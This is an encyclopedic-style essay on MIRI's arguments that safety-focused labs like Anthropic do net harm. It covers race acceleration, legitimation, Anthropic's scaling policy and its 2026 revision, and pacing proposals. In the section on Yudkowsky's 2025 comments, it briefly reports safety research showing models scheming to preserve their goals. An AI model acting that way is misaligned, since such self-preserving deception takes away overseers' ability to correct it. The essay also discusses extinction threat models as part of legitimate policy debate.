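# Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI against safety-focused AI labs such as Anthropic

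## The two sides and how the dispute began

Seven people from OpenAI started Anthropic, an American AI company, in early 2021. They thought OpenAI was putting speed ahead of safety and wanted to develop the same technology more carefully. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a much older nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff study how advanced AI might destroy humanity. Its best-known members argue that companies like Anthropic make that outcome more likely. Both groups grew out of the same small community and have shared some of its funders.

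Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI and has warned about AI for more than two decades. In a 2025 New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, the journalist recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5 percent. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, worked at Microsoft and Google before joining. For most of its history, MIRI mainly researched alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

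Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He was previously OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series*, 2025). Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models of their day. It is also safety-focused, in that it says it exists partly to reduce catastrophic AI risk. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that it has long pitched itself as more responsible than the other leading companies. Its leaders reason that others will build the technology anyway, and that careful developers at the frontier can study the strongest models and set standards for the rest. They call this a "race to the top".

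### What both sides accept

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and neither side thinks it is far off. Anthropic's March 2023 statement of its "core views" forecast that AI would have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade. In early 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that "a country of geniuses in a data center" was just a few years away.

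They also agree that it could go terribly wrong. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 statement that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It wrote that if such a system outclassed human experts and had goals that conflicted with ours, "the consequences could be dire". Two months later Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025, when an interviewer pressed him on stage for a number, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

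The two sides disagree about how hard alignment is likely to be. An Anthropic employee, answering questions under the 2023 statement, described the company's collective view as close to an even split between alignment being fairly easy, taking substantial work, and being close to impossible. The employee added that a one-third chance of the last is "absolutely terrifying". Yudkowsky and Soares assign nearly all their probability to that last case. Soares told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence".

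The two sides even agree that it is hard to tell which scenario we are in. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the good ones until very powerful systems exist, and its staff said their first goal in a bad scenario would be to recognise it. Soares made much the same point to Greenberg, saying that a model's helpful behaviour today fits equally well with it caring about the right things and with it having strange drives that happen to overlap with them. Anthropic's researchers take this uncertainty as a reason to experiment on frontier models, while MIRI takes it as a reason not to build the next ones.

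### Yudkowsky's view in September 2021

When Anthropic was about eight months old, Yudkowsky spent an afternoon in an online chat room answering questions from anonymous invited guests. MIRI later published a lightly edited transcript, in which his comments about Anthropic are much milder than the position people now associate with him.

Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim", saw no way out through hard work alone, and blamed the technical problem above all. In his scenario, DeepMind probably reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability) first and sensibly declines to run it at full power. A year later, somebody else has it. If that were Anthropic, he could "maybe" see its people holding back too. But within another couple of years, Facebook's researchers, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another have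 it as well, and somebody runs it at full power. Even if Anthropic held back, the outcome would be the same.

He wrote a preface after the researcher Andrew Critch reminded him that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. In it he stressed that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic "would rather coordinate than destroy the world". He said anyone who felt the same should not rule out joining up with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, or whoever else was in front, provided that person also preferred not to destroy the world. "Don't be too picky here," he added. He thought this was worth doing even if it gained only a year.

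That advice concerns whom to side with when somebody is close to AGI. It is not a general endorsement of working at Anthropic, and a person could give it and still think the company should never have started. But it does show that in 2021 Yudkowsky counted some of Anthropic's people as possible allies.

He was less enthusiastic about working with them himself. He wanted a few vetted colleagues to do machine-learning research and leave it unpublished, because he thought publishing used up the time remaining. When a guest asked where Anthropic fell short of this, he replied that it "looks like it's a package deal". He would have wanted five particular people there, on a project closed off from the rest of the organisation. He also doubted that the company had time for him, or any interest in AI work beyond "stack more layers", meaning making the same kind of network bigger. These objections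 seem to be more about the terms on which he would work there than about the company's morals. He wished for the same sort of closed project inside DeepMind.

Yudkowsky was much harsher about OpenAI. He said he would reconsider it if it changed its name to "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in the original mission. In a Twitter thread the same year about the social standing of billionaires, he wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its founders had done mattered by comparison. He explained why in February 2023 on the podcast Bankless, whose hosts published a *Full Transcript* (2023). Elon Musk had come to a conference on AI danger, and Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people were finally going to act. The result was OpenAI, which he called nearly the worst possible response because its founders proposed to open up to everyone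 a technology that nobody knew how to control.

Openness was central to the complaint, which may be part of why Anthropic escaped it. By the time of its 2023 statement, the company was not publishing its capabilities research. Still, OpenAI's launch gave Yudkowsky a precedent for what MIRI's people now say about Anthropic. People who were worried about AI had founded a lab and, in his judgment, had made matters far worse.

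A guest also asked about frightening the public. Yudkowsky thought this would probably backfire, though he did not dismiss the idea. It might gain three months or two years, with no plan for using them. Officials might take the fear as a reason for their own country to build AGI first. If a technical miracle arrived, a frightened public might block the project that could use it. He said he had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry, but that Earth "was never going to go down that route".

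### How the position hardened

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a post which most readers took to be serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time, and that people should at least try to improve the odds of survival, however small, and count each improvement as dignity. He had already talked about "trying to die with more dignity" in the 2021 chat.

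Criticism of Anthropic by name increased that December, when Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote a challenge on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares. The two men praised OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan, though they disagreed with it, and called on Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither lab had a plan, even a secret one. They argued that a plan forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place where others can attack them. In the comments, Bensinger said that founding DeepMind and OpenAI had been bad ideas, but he declined to say that founding an AGI company is always wrong, since that would amount to saying humanity should never build AGI.

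Anthropic's statement of core views came out three months later and partly gave them what they had asked for. It described the three scenarios and said that in the worst one, halting AI progress might be the right course. One reader immediately objected that work suited to a world where alignment is easy conflicts with work suited to one where it is hard, because if alignment is nearly impossible, scaling models up quickly to study them is itself the danger.

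Yudkowsky had not yet given up on Anthropic in February 2023. He said on Bankless that after a sabbatical he might "go off to Conjecture or Anthropic", or to Redwood Research, a small alignment nonprofit, though Redwood was the only one he really trusted. He described the heads of the major labs as openly contemptuous of the danger, and said that anybody hoping for a political solution had "frankly not understood the technical problem". He asked what the winning world would even look like, and whether it would involve a treaty under which America and China used nuclear weapons on Russia if it built too large a cluster of chips.

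In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He said that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rule. His estimate of the danger had hardly changed, but he now thought it worth publicly demanding a political remedy, though he had been moving away from that view as recently as February.

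At the start of 2024, MIRI's leaders announced that they were putting policy and public communication ahead of alignment research, and that they aimed for an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had already admitted on the Bankless podcast that many of the institute's research lines "haven't really panned out". He and Soares took their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025.

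The book's title makes no exception for careful developers. Soares told Yascha Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* (2025), that if anyone creates an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely result is "literally everybody on the planet dying". His reason is that developers grow modern AI rather than design it, meaning they understand the process that adjusts the model's trillions of numbers but not what the numbers end up doing. That applies to every frontier lab, whatever its intentions, so the book's argument covers Anthropic even without evidence of any fault particular to it.

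When Yudkowsky did discuss Anthropic that year, his comments were mixed. A reporter asked him about its recent safety research, which included evidence of models scheming to preserve their goals. He thought it was good that Anthropic looked for such behaviour early, which he said "beats not looking". He did not believe its researchers would fake an alarming result for publicity, but he advised readers to suspect "a clever PR game" in statements from its management. The findings did not change his view of superintelligence, because he had expected them sooner or later.

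The record up to the book shows suspicion, some respect for individual researchers, and a firm belief that their work would not be enough. Readers have to piece together the full charge, that Anthropic does more harm than good by existing, from several claims.

### The argument in three premises

- **The acceleration claim:** a safety-focused lab shortens the time left before superintelligence, for instance by adding a strong competitor.
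- **The legitimation claim:** such a lab makes a dangerous project look acceptable to the public, governments, donors and recruits.
- **The futility claim:** safety work done inside labs cannot make superintelligence safe in the time available.

The critics conclude that the lab does net harm. Acceleration and legitimation are harms, and futility removes the main benefit that might have outweighed them. This conclusion depends on what would have happened if the lab had never existed. If OpenAI and Google would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, the acceleration claim fails, however fast Anthropic itself has moved.

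A person can accept any one of these premises without the others. Huamani reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing each other. Someone could agree with that complaint and still believe that a slower Anthropic would do valuable safety work.

A critic could think Anthropic has no effect on the pace of AI development and still dislike the respectability it lends to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, later recalled that he had hesitated because investing might signal approval, and that he had a call with Yudkowsky and Soares about the investment at around that time. He invested anyway. Soares took up the claim about legitimacy in a November 2026 article. The claim probably carries more weight with MIRI now than it could have in 2021. Whether the public finds AI companies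 respectable matters less if no public campaign can succeed, but it matters a great deal now that the goal is a worldwide halt.

Anthropic's people most directly dispute the premise that safety research is futile. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had gone from frustrating theory to large amounts of concrete work with clear goals, and he listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen. Even if he is wrong and none of this work will be enough, it would not follow that Anthropic does harm. In Yudkowsky's 2021 story, Anthropic holds back and the world ends anyway, but the company's existence makes nobody worse off.

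## Does a safety-focused lab speed up the race?

The acceleration claim is that superintelligence will arrive sooner than it would have if Anthropic's founders had done something else with their careers. Anthropic could speed up the race without ever leading it, by showing competitors that something works or by giving them a reason to hurry.

### How a careful lab could use up time

Yudkowsky described one way a lab can speed up the race in a 2021 chat, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He thought of the time left before AGI as a commons that researchers use up for status and pay. Keeping a discovery inside the lab uses up the least time. Announcing and demonstrating it uses up more, and the amount rises further with publishing a paper on the method, then the code, then the trained model. Each step also brings more prestige, so researchers have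 a strong incentive to share more. He also expected labs to stop publishing too late. If they wait until a system is obviously going to scale to AGI, nearly all the prerequisites will already be public, and the next group will need perhaps three more months to get there.

Anthropic looks fairly good on Yudkowsky's scale, since it does not release its models' weights and by 2023 was not publishing its capabilities research. But it sells access to its models, which the scale does not cover. Competitors can see from each release what is now achievable, and they can train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

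An extra competitor can speed up the race even if none of its ideas leak. Rivals may release sooner, test less or raise more money than they would with one fewer competitor.

People and money also come to a lab because it seems responsible. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. A Chinese profile of the company, 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), counts 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine who went the other way. An engineer who leaves OpenAI was already building frontier models, so the move adds little to the total effort, but a safety researcher who would never have joined OpenAI adds to it if they end up making Claude more capable.

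The case that safety-minded investors' money sped up the race is weaker. Tallinn has argued that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same sum from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price, though he allows that naming safety-minded investors may have helped with early recruiting. He is defending his own investment, but he is probably right about the money, given how eager ordinary investors have since been to fund Anthropic.

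### The founders' record at OpenAI

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, all later founders of Anthropic, published a paper on "scaling laws" with several colleagues. They showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Brown was also the first author of the GPT-3 paper that year. So the founders published recipes, which rank high on Yudkowsky's scale.

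They did this even though they were thinking about leaks. According to a profile by The Information, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026), Amodei pushed for "infohazard" reviews at OpenAI to check whether results were too dangerous to share. He also set much of his team's code and many of its chat channels to private. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, and this held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months.

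Estimates of how much the published work sped up AI development are guesses. One critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. Critics point out that Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind these models, yet its executives declined to invest heavily in language models even after GPT-3. This suggests that scaling up was not inevitable in 2020, but also that GPT-3 did not start the race. Google reacted to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, nearly two years after Anthropic's founders had left the company.

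This charge concerns what the founders did at OpenAI. It does not show that Anthropic made things worse, since the founders would presumably have kept scaling models at OpenAI if they had stayed.

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 core views that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. A release could have set off the chatbot boom. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly to avoid being beaten. If so, Anthropic's existence sped up the race even while it was holding back its own model. The report is the best single piece of evidence that a safety-focused lab speeds up the race, though the effect would be months at most, because OpenAI already had the underlying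 model and was preparing GPT-4.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

*Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes an early podcast interview in which Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic said it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A month later, TechCrunch obtained a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which it said outperformed GPT-4, and readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of this dispute takes place, asked what had happened to the earlier policy.

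Anthropic's leaders allegedly gave people a firm commitment not to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed that the company had an explicit policy to that effect. A critic who asked several employees about this says they replied that it had never been an explicit commitment, only something like the working priority of a couple of years earlier.

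A former employee's account fits that reply. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, and then adopted a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it. He joined in October 2024, so he must have learned the early part from others. Anthropic probably did have this policy for a time, but nobody has produced a document in which the company promised to keep it.

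Anthropic certainly competes at the frontier of AI capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the question was whether it could catch Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that Astra drew level on an index that combines many benchmarks.

### Why Anthropic says it has to be there

Anthropic gave its reasons for working on frontier models in its 2023 "Core Views on AI Safety". It argued that many of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level, in which case nobody could study them in small models. It added that some safety methods need a large model because they rely on the model to criticise or supervise answers. The company admitted that safety research at the frontier might hasten dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's.

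Anthropic's leaders also think that rivals copy a winning company and governments listen to it, which is the idea behind their "race to the top". Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies soon after Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, although the British government had also asked the leading companies to set out such policies before its 2023 summit.

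Both reasons rest on the belief that others would build the technology anyway. This argument was weak in 2019, when hardly anyone was training language models at OpenAI's scale. It is much stronger now that several rich companies are close behind one another and would keep racing if one of them were removed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), calls this an "excuse", but he says he is not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you expect to do it more safely. He is confident only that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances.

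Amodei gave his fullest recent defence in October 2026, after the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Four related to speed: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing power to speed up its own AI research. The other five concerned its safety policies, public statements and lobbying.

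Amodei replied that a careful company does far more to raise the industry's standards when it is itself at the frontier, which he called a lesson he had learned repeatedly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises his own list of choices from the past year that helped safety and cost Anthropic money or goodwill:

- supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular
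- filtering biological questions very strictly
- delaying the release of Mythos, a particularly capable model
- publishing policy proposals in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- clashing with the US Department of War over military uses of Claude
- backing export controls
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- writing long risk reports and model documentation
- contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

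Some of Anthropic's sacrifices for safety are easy to see. 虎嗅网 puts the lost military contract at $200 million, and Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. But such sacrifices don't necessarily slow the race. A strict biology filter protects people from misuse of today's model but has no effect on when the next one arrives. Even the Mythos delay slows the race only if Anthropic's researchers or its rivals work more slowly in the meantime. These examples are good evidence that the company will accept losses for safety, but much weaker evidence about whether it slows the race.

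Amodei answered that Calvin's four items about speed were ordinary business and came before his own call to slow the frontier. He did not argue that they had no effect on the pace of AI. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's other items better, including a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

### The need to stay ahead

Zarkesh left Anthropic about three months before publishing his letter in November 2026. He had worked on reinforcement learning and then led a research infrastructure team, and he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He thinks the company's leaders are sincere, and that the trouble starts with their belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who believes this, he argues, has an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead and needs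 a very strong reason to make any decision that might let it fall behind.

He thinks this is how a company that once doubted whether to do capabilities research came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) as desirable. He accuses Anthropic of itself advancing the frontier, speeding up China's progress through distillation, and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improvement.

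Zarkesh's most original point is that if Anthropic's case for racing rests on its competitors being untrustworthy, it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, because thinking better of them would make its own work harder to justify. He noticed in himself the same reluctance to think better of them. Zarkesh can describe how people inside the company reason about falling behind, but he cannot observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic, and he doesn't estimate the time lost. He also gives the company "a great deal of credit" for safety precedents, alignment research and some costly recent steps.

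In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes the usual plan for what Anthropic would do if it stayed ahead, known as "burning the lead". If a global pause is impossible, a careful lab stops just short of superintelligence and spends the remaining months of its lead on alignment, with very advanced AIs doing much of the research. It continues towards superintelligence only when a careless competitor is about to overtake it. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world where the race cannot be stopped.

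The plan requires a lead over competitors that the lab can use for safety work. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes this is what Anthropic is really trying to do and expects the lead to be less than a month. That is plausible because Astra soon matched Fable, although we can't tell much from public releases about what each company has in reserve. A few weeks would be very little time to solve a problem that Anthropic itself thinks might be close to impossible.

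In Alexander's version, careful companies could avoid the problem only by stopping together. Their joint lead over the first company that refuses would then be what matters, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would matter much less if OpenAI counts as careful. But a joint stop requires trust, and by Zarkesh's account Anthropic has an ongoing reason not to trust OpenAI.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

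In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up, but he did not call for a halt. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed within hours. Days before the essay, Fortune (2026) had reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favoured voluntary slowing along with binding rules for all companies.

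Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called the idea a moat for the companies already in front, and rahulxyz complained before the month was out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models since agreeing. Those releases are a weak test, since the companies must have trained the models before the essay appeared. Their decisions about future models are a better one. Zarkesh reports that Anthropic has delayed its next frontier pretraining run (the long first stage of training), moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work and let in external evaluators. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes a reply in which an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. If the delay is as Zarkesh describes, it is the clearest case so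 far of Anthropic giving up speed at the frontier itself.

Agreeing on a rule is harder. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who wrote that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn the pacing ideas into policy language. OpenAI then published its models' perplexity figures, which measure how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for shared limits. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch" because labs guard such numbers closely, but granted that the measure is only a rough guide to danger and might suit OpenAI. Amodei soon published a second long essay on pacing. According to a Chinese report on the letter, 凤凰网's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立* (2026), he gave OpenAI's measure one approving sentence.

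### The charge against MIRI

Anthropic's defenders can reply that Yudkowsky and MIRI sped up the race themselves. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Rob Bensinger denies that MIRI's warnings set off the race.

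Yudkowsky's own account of how Musk came to help found OpenAI gives some support to the charge that MIRI sped up the race. But that charge, like the one against Anthropic, depends on what would have happened otherwise. Musk and Hassabis were ambitious and interested in AI, and they might well have founded or funded labs without MIRI's warnings. Anyone who excuses Anthropic because others would have built the technology anyway should excuse MIRI for the same reason. If the charge against MIRI is true, it hardly helps Anthropic, because it means that worry about AI has already produced at least one lab that sped up the race.

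### A worked example

Even a lab that speeds things up could be worth having if it is enough safer than the others. The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that without the careful lab some other company reaches superintelligence first, with a risk of catastrophe r_other. The careful lab's entry adds a chance q that it gets there first instead, with a lower risk r_careful. But its entry also costs time, which adds d to the risk whoever wins. Entering lowers the total risk only if

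q × (r_other − r_careful) > d

Suppose q is 30%, and the risk is 50% with another lab in front and 40% with the careful one. The left side is then 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points, so entering is worthwhile if the lost time adds less risk than that. If the two risks are instead 99% and 98%, which is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the break-even point falls to 0.3 percentage points. A tenth as much added risk from acceleration is then enough to make the lab a mistake.

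This explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't settle the matter for the pessimists. If alignment is nearly hopeless, a few more months of research hardly reduce the risk either, so d might be tiny too. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what a delay would be for "if we all die at the end". On his view, lost time matters a great deal only if people could use it for something other than alignment research, such as negotiating a worldwide halt. MIRI has been working for such a halt since 2024, so the acceleration claim fits its present position better than its old one.

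The formula also leaves out most of the reasons Anthropic gives for its existence. r_other falls if competitors copy its safeguards or use its published alignment research, so the lab can do good without ever being first, but r_other rises if they cut corners to keep up with it. The value of r_careful isn't fixed either, since a lab with a three-week lead may have to behave much like the company behind it. And the formula holds only if everything depends on who gets there first, but in Yudkowsky's 2021 scenario a later group destroys the world.

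## Does it make the race look acceptable?

According to the legitimation claim, Anthropic could do harm even if it has not sped up the arrival of superintelligence at all, because it could make the race look respectable and people less willing to stop it. A senator who would have voted to shut down an obviously reckless industry might decide that this one can police itself. A graduate who would have refused to work on superintelligence might take the job because the employer seems responsible.

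The evidence concerns Anthropic's voluntary promises about safety and the way its leaders talk about the danger.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company would test new models for dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to somebody making a biological weapon, and models at higher levels needed stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy committed the company to pausing if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level.

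That autumn, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had spent three years at MIRI, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He welcomed the campaign for an AI pause because it built public support, but he thought it lacked a coherent policy. He saw good RSPs as a concrete proposal and a necessary first step, since they set out in advance what would trigger a halt and what would end it.

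Critics on LessWrong doubted that this amounted to a pause. Most of the conditions were tasks Anthropic could simply carry out. It had to protect its model weights well enough that even a state could steal them only at significant expense, be ready to run its tests each time effective computing power grew fourfold, and publish a plan for aligning ASL-4 systems. One critic could not imagine Anthropic wanting to scale up and being unable to. Defenders replied that the order mattered, because Anthropic had promised to finish the work before scaling further.

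The British government asked seven companies for their safety policies ahead of its AI Safety Summit. Soares responded at the end of October that none of the policies were close to adequate, though he thought some were much better than others. He also faulted the government for not asking for independent assessments of the risk.

Hubinger and Soares could have agreed about everything in Anthropic's policy and still disagreed about its effect. An inadequate standard helps if it leads to stronger ones, but it does harm if it satisfies people who would otherwise have demanded a halt. Hubinger's view gained some support in 2025, when California's SB 53 became law, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But each company still sets its own thresholds, so the law doesn't require anyone to stop.

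### The 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the old version, Anthropic was supposed to stop if safeguards were missing, even if its competitors carried on. The new version separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which would need governments or several companies to act together. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company also promised a roadmap of safety goals, a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside review of its assessments under certain conditions.

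The old promise had never been quite unconditional. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) reproduces a footnote in which Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The board could also amend the policy if the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy proposed a change.

Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argued for dropping them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he called himself "affirmatively excited" about the new version. He thought the old one had perverse effects that would grow as models improved, and he wanted people to treat such policies as works in progress. He doubted that either version could keep risk low while it was voluntary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gives the company's main reason, which is that blindly following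 the old rule would not make the world safer while competitors pressed ahead. Amodei defended the change in October as necessary for flexibility, after Nathan Calvin had listed it among his complaints.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and critics asked why it had made the promise. Karnofsky pointed out that he had long recommended escape clauses for when a company without such commitments was close to building more capable models. A critic replying to Karnofsky's post accepted that this was true of Karnofsky, but not of the Anthropic employees he had talked to over the years. He said they had certainly not told him that the RSP held only if every competitor adopted something similar.

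Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy at all, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* then asked where he had said so in advance. Soares came close in 2023 when he judged the promise inadequate, but he didn't predict that the company would withdraw it.

A promise reassures people only while they believe it, so if the RSP did make the race look acceptable, it mostly did so before February 2026. Publicly dropping the promise to pause probably weakened that effect. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms, said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" to show it was open for business. Karnofsky himself raised the worry that regulators would now take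 companies' commitments less seriously. Regulators could equally conclude that only a law can hold companies to their commitments.

### Samin's case

Three months before the revision, Mikhail Samin, a critic outside MIRI, had asked Anthropic's employees whether their leaders would keep a promise if it meant falling behind. His post argued that the company's formal safeguards were weaker than they looked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors and is supposed to guard the company's mission. Samin wrote that these directors might be unable to fire the chief executive, depending on an unpublished agreement with investors. He also wrote that one of them, Reed Hastings, had shown no notable concern about extinction.

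He also wrote that Anthropic had quietly weakened the RSP well before 2026 by dropping a promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic recorded that change in a marked-up PDF, but its web page on the policy's history did not highlight it.

Samin's most damaging charge was that Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and required departing employees to keep the clauses secret. He reported that it retreated only after the public criticised OpenAI for doing something similar. Such clauses matter to legitimation because they silence the people best placed to say that a company is less careful than it looks.

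Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that Samin had collected evidence of shady conduct. But he thought Samin had written the post to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to work out what had happened. He also thought that calling Anthropic untrustworthy meant little without a comparison to other labs or to companies in general, and that leaders sometimes change their minds honestly. Another reader replied that intent didn't matter, because Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them. On the narrow question of whether Anthropic makes the race look acceptable, that reader seems right, because an unannounced change of mind misleads people who relied on a promise as much as a lie does.

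### How loudly Anthropic warns

Rob Bensinger made MIRI's most detailed complaint about Anthropic's public statements in a 2026 exchange with Scott Alexander. He did not deny that the company's leaders have said frightening things, but he judged the statements by their average message, giving more weight to those Anthropic tries to make more visible. He thought the message this conveys to someone who knows nothing about the subject is that AI is a big deal with benefits and costs, and that a responsible company has it under control.

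One of Bensinger's examples was Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei had given it only when asked, and Bensinger thought nobody outside the field would know what the phrase meant. Anthropic has no urgent banner on its home page asking people to write to Congress. Amodei had described long-term risks to lawmakers as abstract and distant, and suggested working first on more imminent ones that would "serve as practice". Bensinger found that indefensible from somebody who expects extremely powerful AI within a few years.

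Alexander thought the quarrel was really about careful phrasing, especially at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. There is a good case for such care, since someone who sounds hysterical may lose the audience before the evidence gets stronger, and an early demand for drastic laws can provoke a backlash. Bensinger replied that Anthropic was careful in exactly the wrong direction, guarding against sounding alarmist when it should have been checking every tweet for any hint that this was business as usual.

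In September 2026, Anthropic staff gave his complaint some support. Jacob Coxon wrote on resigning that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger, by then Anthropic's alignment science lead, said Coxon was right that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He could say this in public and keep his job, which counts against the idea that the company stops its staff from speaking openly, but his comments were much blunter than its usual announcements.

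### "The Adolescence of Technology"

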